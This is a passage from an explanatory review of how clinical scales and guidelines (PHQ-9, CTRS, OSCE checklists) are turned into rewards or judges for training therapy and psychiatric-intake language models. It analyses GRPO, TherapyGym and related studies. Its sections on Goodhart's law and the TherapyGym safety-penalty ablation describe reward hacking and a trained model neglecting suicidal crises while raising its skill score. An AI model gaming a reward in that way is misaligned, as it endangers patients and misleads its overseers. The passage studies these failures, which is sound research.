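# Using Expert Guidelines and Clinical Instruments to Reward or Guide Language Models

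## Clinical scales, guidelines and how a score steers a language model

The health professions have written standards for good work. Psychotherapy trainers rate recorded sessions on scales, doctors give patients symptom questionnaires, examiners check trainees against a list of required questions, and professional bodies publish treatment guidelines. Researchers in artificial intelligence now apply these documents to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some turn a document into a score and train the model to raise it, while others turn it into a rule that the model's output must satisfy. A program can check a mathematics answer against a key, but no such key exists for a conversation with a depressed person, and a clinical scale looks like the closest available substitute.

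### What the documents measure

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) measures how competently a therapist delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on a patient's thoughts and habits. A trained rater reviews a session and scores the therapist from 0 to 6 on each of 11 items. On the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), patients report how often each of nine symptoms of depression has bothered them, and no item covers their treatment. A high CTRS total means that a session looked like competent therapy, but the patient may not have improved. A falling PHQ-9 total means that the patient reports fewer symptoms, though the therapist may have had little to do with that. The choice of scale therefore determines whether a model is rewarded for how it conducts therapy or for changes in patients' reported symptoms.

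A clinical instrument is a standard set of items, with fixed scoring rules, that researchers have tested on people. A guideline lists recommendations for a given kind of case, usually with conditions, and has no total score. Two guidelines can contradict each other. For example, Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021) note in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* that the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening for depression, while its Canadian and British counterparts do not. A developer who builds a score from one of these guidelines is therefore adopting its position on screening.

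Much work on language models uses a looser kind of document, the rubric, which is a list of criteria for marking an answer or a conversation. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define it as "a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs" and ask that the criteria be independent of one another and possible to mark reproducibly. These requirements concern how people write the criteria, so a rubric can meet them without anyone having checked that two markers agree or that high-scoring answers help patients. Clinical instruments come with some evidence on such points, which is most of their appeal.

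### Scoring and testing the PHQ-9

The nine items of the PHQ-9 are the criteria for depression in DSM-IV, the fourth edition of the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses: loss of interest, low mood, disturbed sleep, tiredness, changed appetite, feeling like a failure, poor concentration, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Patients rate each item for the past two weeks from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) set the lower limits of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression at 5, 10, 15 and 20. They chose these numbers partly because they are easy for clinicians to remember, after finding that other cut points made no noticeable difference to the results.

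A total of 10 or more is the usual signal of possible major depression. To test it, Kroenke and colleagues had a mental health professional telephone 580 patients within 48 hours of their filling in the form and interview them without knowing their scores. The interviewers diagnosed major depression in 41. Two proportions summarise how well the questionnaire agreed:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Of the 41 patients with major depression, 36 scored 10 or more, which gives 88%.
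- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test leaves alone. Of the other 539 patients, 472 scored below 10, which also gives 88%.

Of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more, only 36, about a third, had major depression. Half of the other 67 had a milder depressive disorder. Major depression affected just 7% of the sample, so even a small error rate among the many patients without it produced more false positives than true positives.

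Twenty years later, Negeri and colleagues pooled the individual records of 44,503 people from 100 studies, separating them by the type of interview used for diagnosis. Semistructured interviews are conducted by trained clinicians, who follow a guide but may probe further, while fully structured interviews use only scripted questions so that lay interviewers can conduct them. The Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI) is a short scripted interview designed to err on the side of diagnosing people.

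| Source | Interview that supplied the diagnosis | People | Sensitivity at 10 | Specificity at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kroenke and colleagues | Structured interview by a mental health professional | 580 | 88% | 88% |
| Negeri and colleagues | Semistructured | 11,234 | 85% | 85% |
| Negeri and colleagues | MINI | 16,102 | 74% | 89% |
| Negeri and colleagues | Other fully structured | 17,167 | 64% | 88% |

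The original result held up well when the PHQ-9 was compared with semistructured interviews. Compared with scripted interviews, the questionnaire appears to miss 26% to 36% of cases. Negeri and colleagues plausibly suggest that scripted interviews diagnose depression in many people who do not have it, so some of the cases the PHQ-9 appears to miss are not real cases.

The questionnaire's accuracy also depends on who answers it. Among neurology patients, *The validity and reliability of the PHQ-9 on screening of depression* reports a sensitivity of 54.4% at the usual cut-off of 10. A cut-off of 5 worked best in that group, raising sensitivity to 91.2% but producing more false alarms. In primary care in Botswana, *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression* reports 68.6% sensitivity and 79.6% specificity at a cut-off of 10. Because the Botswana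 study used the MINI, the fair comparison is with the 74% sensitivity and 89% specificity in the table, and both of its figures are lower.

### Reliability, validity and coverage

Reliability is how closely different raters, or repeated ratings, agree. Kroenke and colleagues reported two measures of it. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when the items of a scale rise and fall together, was 0.89 in one group of 3,000 patients and 0.86 in another. When the interviewer asked the nine questions again by telephone, the two sets of totals correlated at 0.84 and their averages were almost identical (5.08 and 5.03).

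Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its intended subject for a stated use. Kroenke and colleagues had good evidence for using totals to flag probable cases and grade severity. Primary care patients with totals of 20 or more reported that symptoms had disrupted their usual activities on about 28 days in the past three months, against 2.4 days for those who scored 1 to 4. The researchers had no evidence yet that a fall in one patient's total tracks that patient's recovery, because they had measured everyone only once, which they named as the study's main limitation. Negeri and colleagues left people recruited in psychiatric settings out of their pooled analysis because screening is meant to find unrecognised depression, so their percentages do not describe people already in therapy.

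A measure can be reliable without being valid. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-9 depression screening tool*, describe fully scripted interviews as potentially more reliable but possibly less valid than semistructured ones. A script reduces disagreement between interviewers by removing their judgement, but a correct diagnosis may depend on that judgement.

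Coverage is the share of what matters in a task that the items or rules address. The PHQ-9 covers all nine diagnostic criteria but omits loneliness and anxiety. Kroenke and colleagues concede that clinicians may want those too, but suspect that a broader scale would be worse at telling depression from general distress. That seems a fair trade for a one-page screening form. They also expect the clinician to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania before making a diagnosis. The total score doesn't include these checks, so they are missing when a training program receives only the total.

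### Why the evidence does not transfer to a model that does the scoring

Training takes many thousands of ratings, far more than clinicians could provide, so developers use a language model as a judge that applies the instrument's items to a text. Ravenda, Bahrainian and colleagues (2025) show how this scoring works in *Are LLMs effective psychological assessors?* They had language models fill in the Beck Depression Inventory-II, a depression questionnaire with a maximum of 63 points, on behalf of Reddit users. For each item, a search step picked out the person's most relevant posts, and the model read them and chose one of the item's four answers. They write this as f(Text, Itemᵢ) → Sᵢ, where Sᵢ is the item's score. The sum of the item scores places the person in a band from minimal to severe depression.

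Ravenda and colleagues compared the models' answers with questionnaires that the same users had completed themselves, in one collection of 20 people and another of 70. This comparison was necessary because the Beck inventory was validated for people reporting on themselves, who know things like how they slept last week, while the models had access only to what users chose to post. The method matched or beat earlier systems on these benchmarks, and having a model answer the inventory item by item could give better results than asking it directly about depression.

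Accuracy also depended on the language model, the search method and the wording of the prompt. Small models did markedly worse when told to reason step by step. An "automated Beck score" is therefore a different measurement for each combination of model, search method and prompt, and evidence for one combination does not carry over to the others. Ravenda and colleagues also switched off the randomness in their models' answers so that repeated readings would give the same score. This makes the scores more repeatable, as a script does for an interviewer, but does not make them more valid.

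A clinical score may also mean less when the scale is applied to a language model's own words. A high Cronbach's alpha means that patients' symptoms tend to occur together, so each item is partly a sign of the others. Therapist scales probably rely on a similar pattern, since someone who opens a session with a clear agenda has usually had training that shows in their other skills too. A language model can produce a textbook agenda without having those other skills. The item still detects the agenda correctly, but inferring competence from it depends on how skills cluster in people, and nobody has shown that a model's skills cluster the same way. The same doubt applies when a simulated patient, a language model instructed to play someone with a given history, fills in a PHQ-9, because it has no sleep or appetite to report on.

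Developers can test whether the judge applies the scale as people do by having trained human raters score the same model-written conversations and comparing the two sets of scores item by item. The conversations would need to be as varied as those training is likely to produce. Even with good agreement, developers would need data on patients' outcomes to know whether the conversations that score well help patients.

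### From document to reward

The route from a clinical document to a change in a model's behaviour has four links: items, judge, number and training. Someone first chooses the items, either by adopting an instrument whole or by writing checks out of a guideline. The judge then scores a conversation on each. A formula combines the item scores, commonly as a weighted average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i m_i}$$

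Here sᵢ is the score on item i, mᵢ is the highest possible score on that item, and wᵢ is the item's weight. With equal weights, a CTRS total of 33 out of 66 becomes 0.5. This number is the reward, and training adjusts the model, called the policy, to increase it.

Adding item scores into a total loses information. On the PHQ-9, a patient who answers "nearly every day" to thoughts of death or self-harm and "not at all" to everything else has a total of 3, in the lowest band. A competent clinician would look beyond that total. In the questionnaire's separate diagnostic rule, Kroenke and colleagues make an exception for this item, counting it as a symptom if the patient has had such thoughts at all. An average has no such exception unless the developer adds one, for instance as a constraint that the output must meet whatever its score.

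A judge can give the reward once, by scoring the finished conversation, or after each step, which is called a process reward. Scoring each step can catch a bad interview that still reached a sound conclusion, but the judge must be able to evaluate part of a conversation, and most therapist scales are designed for a whole session.

The main alternative to written items is a learned reward model. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train a second model to predict the preference. This model then supplies the score. It can pick up qualities that nobody thought to write down, but Chen and colleagues object that it reduces many qualities to one coarse signal that offers little insight into why an answer did badly.

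### How training uses the number

Many recent projects train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for mathematical problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect, so that the policy can learn from doing better or worse than expected. GRPO saves that expense. It samples several answers to the same prompt and takes their average reward as the expectation. Each answer's advantage is its distance from the average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

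$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a policy writes four replies to one patient message and the judge scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4, so the differences are −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2. Their squares average 0.02, whose square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.141. Dividing gives advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. (Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, as does the code in Yamani, in *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath*, a tutorial; the outer values then shrink to about ±1.22 and their direction stays the same.)

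Training next makes every word fragment in the best reply somewhat more probable and every fragment in the worst less so. In the basic version, all fragments of a reply share one advantage, so even a clumsy sentence in the best reply becomes more probable. With a process reward, each fragment's advantage is calculated from the scores of the steps that end after it. Clipping limits how much any one update can improve the training objective by shifting these probabilities. A penalty, the KL term, grows as the policy drifts away from a reference copy of itself. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, and the small changes add up over many thousands of questions.

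When a clinical scale supplies the scores, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences between replies. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.52 produce exactly the same advantages as the example above, so when four replies are about equally good, a judging error of 0.01 affects the update as much as a real difference would. Random errors tend to average out over many prompts, but a consistent bias, such as one towards longer replies, does not. A judge that is equally generous to every reply does no harm, because subtracting the mean cancels the generosity. If all four replies score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This will happen often with a short list of yes-or-no items.

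GRPO therefore uses an instrument in a way that its validation seldom tested. The PHQ-9 studies show that a cutoff of 10 separates groups of people reasonably well. Training relies on score differences of a few hundredths to identify the better of two replies to the same message. This is a new stated use, in the sense described above, and it needs its own evidence.

A developer can also use the same scores without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the developer samples the four replies, has the judge score them, and shows the user only the one that got 0.6. The policy doesn't change, so the system has to generate and judge the extra replies for every message. The judge's mistakes also matter here, because the more replies there are to choose from, the more likely the judge is to have overrated the winner.

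### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. A patient's PHQ-9 total falls when the depression lifts, but also when somebody persuades the patient to tick lower boxes. The PHQ-9's original researchers had little reason to worry about persuasion, because nobody in their clinics stood to gain from a low total. If a chatbot is rewarded for the fall in the total, training reinforces whatever lowers it, and persuasion may well be easier than treatment. Improving a score without improving what it stands for is called gaming, or reward hacking.

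The KL penalty is one standard defence, since a policy that stays close to its starting point is less likely to find such routes. Yamani warns that too weak a penalty may let a model learn reward-hacking behaviour, while a stronger one slows all learning. The penalty measures only distance from the starting point, so it restrains improvements as much as harmful changes.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a defence for learned reward models, in which developers keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% of older data, so that it keeps up with the policy. This is harder with a clinical instrument. A developer can retrain or replace the judge, but if they rewrite the items after each round of training, the new items will not have been tested on people, and that testing was the reason for choosing an instrument.

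## A therapist rating scale as the reward: TherapyGym

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University used the CTRS as a reward to train a small language model to conduct cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). One language model played the patients, another marked each finished session, and GRPO reinforced the sessions that earned a higher reward than others with the same patient. The trained model improved a great deal on the scale, and clinicians who did not know which model they were reading also rated it higher. How much this would help patients is uncertain, because the evidence linking therapists' ratings on the scale to patients' recovery is limited.

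### How clinicians marked the simulated sessions

The team collected ratings from clinicians to check a language model judge against before relying on it. They generated 116 conversations, using seven language models as the therapist so that the quality would vary. Each conversation had ten messages, five of them from the therapist, which Huang and colleagues liken to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy. Two licensed practitioners, both co-authors of the paper, rated the conversations on the 11 CTRS items. They also answered four yes-or-no safety questions outside the scale: whether the therapist gave medical advice, and whether it failed to address a crisis, abuse, or severe difficulty in daily functioning.

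The CTRS describes what earns each even-numbered score, and raters use the odd numbers for cases in between. On the agenda item, a therapist who sets no agenda gets 0, and one whose agenda is vague or incomplete gets 2. Working out an agenda of specific problems with the patient earns 4. For a 6, the therapist must also set priorities that suit the available time and follow them. This is hard to fit into five messages, especially since other items require the therapist to check the patient's understanding throughout and assign homework for the coming week. A format this short may favour a brisk, procedural therapist over one who listens first.

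Both practitioners marked 23 of the conversations, and only one marked each of the rest, so all the evidence on agreement comes from those 23. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.23 to 0.72 across the 11 items. The table instead gives the values in the revised paper's appendix, which differ slightly, because they include margins of error. Its last column shows the clinicians' average ratings of the model before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

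| CTRS item | What the therapist should do | Alpha (95% margin) | Rating before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Agree on target problems for the session | 0.46 (±0.31) | 0.04 → 0.48 |
| Feedback | Ask for and respond to the patient's reactions | 0.66 (±0.28) | 0.16 → 0.60 |
| Understanding | Listen and show empathy | 0.44 (±0.40) | 0.26 → 0.67 |
| Interpersonal Effectiveness | Show warmth, confidence and professionalism | 0.37 (±0.33) | 0.38 → 0.67 |
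| Collaboration | Encourage the patient to take an active part | 0.61 (±0.30) | 0.15 → 0.55 |
| Pacing | Use the time efficiently | 0.70 (±0.21) | 0.17 → 0.58 |
| Guided Discovery | Help patients to draw their own conclusions | 0.23 (±0.45) | Not in the reward |
| Focusing | Stay with the key thoughts or behaviours | 0.41 (±0.43) | 0.13 → 0.67 |
| Strategy for Change | Choose suitable CBT techniques | 0.50 (±0.30) | 0.09 → 0.59 |
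| CBT Techniques | Carry the techniques out | 0.36 (±0.44) | Not in the reward |
| Homework | Assign tasks for the coming week | 0.70 (±0.20) | 0.01 → 0.36 |

Huang and colleagues compare their average alpha of 0.52 with a reliability coefficient of 0.59 from a 1986 study of the scale on human sessions. The comparison is rough because these are different statistics, but trained raters evidently disagree a good deal about human therapists too.

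### Dropping two skills

The team left Guided Discovery and CBT Techniques out of the reward because the raters agreed too little on them. This was sensible, since a model trained on scores that clinicians cannot reproduce would learn mostly noise. The choice of which items to drop is harder to defend. The team dropped CBT Techniques, with an alpha of 0.36, but kept Interpersonal Effectiveness, with an alpha of 0.37, and 23 conversations are too few to distinguish those values. (CBT Techniques did worse on another statistic, with a correlation of 0.28.) Huang and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.4 in the first version of the paper, from February 2026, and at 0.35 in the revised version. Interpersonal Effectiveness, whose alpha fell from 0.51 to 0.37 in the recalculated figures, would have missed the earlier cutoff.

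Dropping two of the 11 items removes more coverage than the count suggests. Six of the nine remaining items, from Agenda to Pacing, describe good conduct in almost any structured talking treatment. The two dropped items are close to the core of CBT, where the therapist questions patients about a belief until they see for themselves whether it holds up. The reward still covers choosing a technique and setting homework, but not how well the therapist does this questioning. Raters probably disagree about the questioning because judging it takes clinical skill. If so, filtering items for reliability will tend to remove the ones that demand the most expertise.

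In one sample session, as printed by Huang and colleagues, the trained model's five messages contain no questions. The patient describes anxiety about becoming intimate with a partner again, and the model replies that the patient is catastrophising, "assuming the worst without evidence", though it has not asked what the evidence is. The annotations mark this reply as identifying the patient's automatic thoughts. They mark the opening message, "Let me try to break this down and offer some perspective and support", as finding out what the patient wants from the session. The model does much better in another printed session, where it asks the patient to recall a moment of perfectionism and then asks what they feared would happen. The patient arrives at a fear of being judged incapable.

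Huang and colleagues checked whether training had neglected the two missing skills, which the judge still scored. On new patient profiles, Guided Discovery rose from 0.11 to 0.75 and CBT Techniques from 0.07 to 0.63. These gains are encouraging, given the earlier doubt about whether a language model's skills come in clusters as a therapist's do. But the scores come only from the judge, and the clinicians could not supply a dependable standard for these two items. The judge also rates all the items in one reading, so a good general impression could raise every score together.

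### How the reward trades skill against safety

The judge reads a whole conversation and returns the item scores and safety flags. The reward combines them:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{c_i}{6} \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{4} \lambda_j f_j$$

Here cᵢ is the score from 0 to 6 on skill i and wᵢ is its weight. The flag fⱼ is 1 if the judge found safety failure j and 0 otherwise, and λⱼ is the penalty for that failure.

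Because the formula subtracts safety failures from skill points, a high enough skill score can outweigh a safety failure. Suppose all nine skills have equal weights that add up to 1, and each safety flag subtracts 0.25. A therapist who scores 4 out of 6 on every skill but ignores a patient's suicidal crisis gets 4/6 − 0.25 = 0.417. One who scores 2 out of 6 on every skill and handles the crisis properly gets 2/6 = 0.333. Training would reinforce the first conversation over the second. The order would reverse only if the first therapist received another flag, which would lower that score to 0.167.

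Huang and colleagues actually used a smaller penalty of 0.1 per flag, with a weight of 1 on each skill. Read literally, their formula sums the skills to a maximum of nine points, so one extra point on a single item (worth 0.167) outweighs a safety flag. They may have averaged the skills instead, as one of their captions indicates. Averaging would also fit their remark that a penalty of 0.2 often made the reward negative early in training. The untrained model averaged 0.16 for skill with about 1.5 flags per conversation, so at that penalty its reward would be about −0.14 if the skills are averaged but +1.14 if they are summed. Even with averaging, at the 0.1 penalty, a conversation with one flag that scores 3 out of 6 gets 0.4, which beats the 0.33 for a safe one that scores 2 out of 6.

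A penalty this small can still work, because GRPO compares only conversations with the same simulated patient. If four of these conversations have equal skill scores and the judge flags one, the flagged conversation gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, however small the penalty is. But the penalty can fail when the flagged conversation is also the most skilful. If its skill average is 0.7 and the others' are 0.5, its reward after the penalty is 0.6, which is still higher than the others' 0.5, so its advantage is +1.73.

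The obvious remedy is a larger penalty, or a veto on any flagged conversation. Huang and colleagues tried penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 and found that training became unstable, which they attributed to the negative rewards. That explanation is doubtful, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a reward below zero does no harm in itself. A more likely cause is that the judge is unreliable on safety. It flagged 52 conversations for mishandling a crisis, but the clinicians agreed on only 21 of them and marked five failures that it had missed. Averaged over the three types of failure that occurred, 41% of its flags were correct and it caught 90% of the real failures. Over-flagging is reasonable in a screening tool when a person checks the flags, but nobody checks them in training, so a larger penalty makes the model learn more from false alarms.

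Huang and colleagues first claimed 99% accuracy for the safety flags. The revised paper, which uses relabelled data, no longer makes that claim, and its counts give an accuracy of 80%. In a separate test, the team inserted medical advice into conversations, and the judge caught all 30 cases.

### Training and its results

Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters, was trained as the therapist. The similarly sized Gemma3-4B played the patients, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the judge. Huang and colleagues used a program that generates variations to expand an existing set of 106 patient profiles to 13,093, then drew 4,480 for the main run. Each of the 280 updates used 16 profiles with four conversations each, for a total of 17,920 conversations. They put the cost at about $700, most of it for the judge.

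To test the result, the two practitioners marked 20 conversations from the original model and 20 from the trained one without knowing which was which.

| Measure | Marked by | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average skill, first version of the paper | Clinicians | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Average skill, revised version | Clinicians | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Average skill, both versions | Judge | 0.16 | 0.59 |
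| Average safety violations | Clinicians | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Average safety violations | Judge | 0.38 | 0.13 |

The model's score from clinicians rose from 0.15 to 0.57, or from about 0.9 to 3.4 points per item on the original scale, where 3 means satisfactory. The abstract of the revised paper still gives the older figures. The model improved least on Interpersonal Effectiveness, where it had started highest, and made large gains on Agenda and Strategy, where it had started near zero.

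The safety figures average four kinds of failure, one of which, medical advice, never occurred, so they make the conversations look safer than they were. Clinicians judged that the original model failed to address a crisis in 50% of its conversations and the trained model in 20%. Failures to address impaired functioning fell from 80% to 40%, and failures to address abuse stayed at 20%.

The most informative experiment removed the safety penalty and trained on skill alone. By the judge's scores, the skill average still rose to 0.53, but safety violations rose from 0.38 before training to 0.43, compared with 0.13 when the penalty was included. Crisis failures rose from 60% to 70% of conversations. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to game the skill reward. The result looks more like a gap in coverage, because the CTRS has no item for suicide risk or abuse, and the model may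 have genuinely improved at the skills it measures while neglecting everything else. The penalty did not reduce skill, since the model trained with it reached 0.59. Each figure comes from a single training run, though, so the small difference between 0.53 and 0.59 may be chance.

Part of the improvement was possible without training the model. Its original instructions were only to act as a professional CBT therapist and to be colloquial and concise, and they didn't mention an agenda or homework. When a program rewrote these instructions using the judge's feedback, the skill average rose from 0.23 to 0.49, compared with 0.59 for GRPO. Better instructions therefore account for nearly three quarters of the gain, and they produced more homework than GRPO did.

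### What the clinicians' marks can confirm

The judge is a reasonable substitute for the clinicians. The rank correlation between its scores and theirs averaged 0.56, compared with 0.58 between the two clinicians. The judge agreed with the clinicians most on Collaboration and Strategy, both at 0.67, and least on Agenda, at 0.30.

These correlations come from conversations by seven models of very different quality, which makes the conversations easier to rank. In training, the judge has to rank four conversations between the same model and the same simulated patient. It probably agrees less well with clinicians on these, and Huang and colleagues do not report testing this.

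They did look for signs that the model had merely learned to please this judge:

- Two other language models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also preferred the trained model. They disagreed about the level, however: the original model got 0.19 from Claude and 0.44 from o3-mini for the same 30 conversations.
- A clinician from outside the project rated ten sessions from each model without knowing the source, and gave the original 0.19 and the trained one 0.69.
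- The team rewrote therapist messages in 320 sessions to include more CBT jargon, raising the average count of such terms from 1.9 to 6.4. The judge's score did not rise (0.232 before, 0.228 after), and padding the messages had no effect either.

The jargon test rules out the crudest form of gaming, but a person designed those edits, and hundreds of rounds of training may produce a subtler form. The outside clinician's ratings are better evidence, although they come from one person rating 20 sessions. Together with the two practitioners' blinded marks, they make it unlikely that the gain only reflects Claude's preferences.

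However, all of these raters used the CTRS, so their agreement shows only that the judge applies the scale much as clinicians do. It doesn't show whether the behaviors the scale rates, such as setting an agenda, help patients.

Two of the paper's other results suggest that the scale, as applied here, does not fully match good practice. The judge also scored 133 counselling sessions led by human clinicians, which other researchers had already labelled as high or low in quality. It separated the groups well, with averages of 0.41 and 0.13 over all 11 items, but the trained model scored 0.61, well above the good human counsellors. Some of that gap arises because the sessions come from a collection of motivational interviewing, a different method that wouldn't be expected to include a CBT agenda. The difference in method doesn't explain the gap on Understanding, where the judge gave the good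 counsellors 0.62 and the four-billion-parameter model 0.77. The other result comes from training the same model to imitate real CBT therapists from session transcripts, which lowered its skill average from 0.23 to 0.15. Copying one reply at a time may lose the structure of a session, or real therapists may not talk in a way that scores well within five messages.

### Whether patients of high-scoring therapists do better

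Psychotherapy researchers have studied this question in people for decades. They distinguish adherence from competence. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence*, define adherence as how accurately the therapist delivers the elements of a treatment. Competence is how skilfully the therapist delivers them. The CTRS mainly measures competence, though items such as Homework also record whether the therapist used the prescribed element at all.

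Therapists' competence and adherence mostly have small correlations with patients' outcomes. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* summarises several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Across different kinds of psychotherapy, the correlation between competence and outcome was 0.17 by one estimate and between 0.03 and 0.07 by others, which are too low to distinguish from zero. For CBT alone it was higher, at 0.38 in depression and 0.24 in mixed disorders. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in outcomes associated with competence, which is about 3% for the 0.17 estimate, 14% for CBT in depression and 6% for CBT in mixed disorders. Adherence seems to matter even less, at least for young people. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* describes a meta-analysis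 of therapy for children and adolescents in which adherence explained under 1% of the variation in outcomes.

The figure of 0.38 is the best argument for TherapyGym's choice of scale, but it probably makes the scale look better than it is. Most of these studies rated sessions with real patients. When a patient is motivated and already improving, it is easy to agree on an agenda and review the homework, so the therapist looks competent because the patient is doing well.

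These studies also tend to understate any effect of competence, because the therapists' scores fall in a narrow range. The therapists have usually had training, and most pass a competence threshold afterwards, so the studies compare good therapists with slightly better ones. TherapyGym raised its model's score from 0.15 to 0.57, a much wider range than one would expect among trained therapists, so these correlations are little help in predicting the effect of such a large increase.

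*The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* reports that Branson and colleagues found no steady relationship between therapists' CBT competence and their patients' results, but the most competent tenth had the best outcomes and the least competent tenth the worst. If competence works like that, raising a model from the bottom of the scale could help patients a great deal, while further gains in the middle might add almost nothing. TherapyGym's reward rises by the same amount for every point. Past a certain level, training would therefore push the model to earn points that no longer help anyone, and this is also where gaming the scale is most likely to be rewarded.

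All of this evidence concerns human therapists, and it may not carry over to a model that learned the scored behaviours directly. The way to find out would be to assign patients at random to the original or the trained model, with proper supervision, and compare their symptoms some weeks later. Huang and colleagues have not done this, and they state that their simulated results do not establish any benefit to real patients. (Simulated patients may also make the measured gains look larger than they are.)

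### Shortened and rescaled versions of the CTRS

TherapyGym uses a language model to rate ten-message conversations on a nine-item scale. This already differs noticeably from the instrument that earlier researchers tested on recordings of therapists, and other projects have changed the scale further while keeping its name.

In *Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Language Models to Deliver Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, Tahir (2024) trained three small models on synthetic therapy transcripts and had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate their sessions. He kept all 11 CTRS items but replaced the 0 to 6 scale with ten verbal grades, from "Severely Deficient" to "Outstanding", which he converted to numbers from 1 to 10. His best model averaged 67.86, which is above the original CTRS maximum of 66. He also deleted the therapist's last message from each transcript so that a session summary wouldn't bias the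 ratings. Therapists often assign homework at the end, so this could lower the score on the homework item. Tahir concedes that his changes affect the scale's validity in unpredictable ways, so nobody can say what a score of 67.86 means. He presents the work as a pilot, and the paper is more candid than most in this area.

*CCD-CBT* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Lanzhou University, cuts the scale to six items: Understanding, Interpersonal Effectiveness, Collaboration, Guided Discovery, Focusing and Strategy. The group uses the shortened scale both to filter synthetic training conversations and to evaluate the finished model. The selection is almost the opposite of one based on rater agreement in TherapyGym, since it omits Homework, Pacing and Feedback, on which the Stanford raters agreed best, and keeps Guided Discovery, on which they agreed worst. The study the group cites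 for the scale concerns a revised edition. The group reports validating its automatic rater, but that doesn't establish whether six items can stand in for 11.

The short scale removes very little when used as a filter. The group discarded conversations that averaged below 4 out of 6, were badly formatted or were too short, and kept 98% of the candidates. Either GPT-4o writes competent therapy nearly every time or the language model that rates the conversations scores them too highly. In the same group's later project, *DMT-CBT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the filter rejected 3.9% of sessions for scoring 3 or lower on any item. The group also asked two licensed experts to apply the quality criteria to 100 sessions. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), which leaves considerable doubt about which sessions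 deserved to be rejected.

Scores from these versions are not comparable, even though all the papers call them CTRS scores. In *CCD-CBT*, a Qwen model with no training on the therapy data averaged 4.11 out of 6 on Strategy. The untrained Qwen model in *TherapyGym* scored 0.03 out of 1 on the same item, or about 0.2 out of 6. The models differ in size and generation, and the conversations differ in length, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Much of it must come from the judges and their instructions, so a developer can get a respectable CTRS score by changing the judge.

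## An examination rubric as the reward: training for psychiatric intake

When a change of judge can move a score this much, a developer needs to know how much of a trained model's improvement comes from the judge. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), a group led by Google DeepMind, measured this in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*. They trained a model to conduct the first interview with a new psychiatric patient, in which the clinician takes a history, works out the plausible diagnoses and proposes a plan. Psychiatrists played patients for the model before and after training, and other psychiatrists marked the transcripts without knowing which version had produced them. The trained model got the higher mark in about three quarters of the cases. By a standard measure of effect size, the improvement looked twice as large when a language model marked the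 same transcripts, and three times as large when a language model also played the patients.

### How medical schools examine with standardised patients

To mark conversations fairly, many medical schools use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which Harden and colleagues introduced in 1975. As *Examining Skills and Abilities During the Pandemic* describes it, candidates complete a series of timed tasks at "stations", usually separate rooms, where trained actors play the patients. An examiner watches each encounter, fills in a checklist and usually gives an overall rating. The actors are called standardised patients because they present the same illness in the same way to every candidate.

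One station is weak evidence of a candidate's overall ability, because the candidate may happen to know that illness well. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* reports that each station lasts 5 to 15 minutes and that an examination with more than 10 stations can be reliable. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* adds that reliability also depends on having several trained examiners and consistent actors.

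There is less agreement about validity, since a candidate who does well with an actor may do worse in a real clinic. In *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills*, Marwaha (2011) examined the British OSCE that doctors must pass to become senior psychiatrists. He thought it probably covered the right content, but found its authenticity poor and other forms of validity untested.

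Schmidgall and colleagues used the format for both training and testing. Language models filled the roles of actor and examiner in training, and psychiatrists filled both roles in the main test.

### Generated cases and guarded patients

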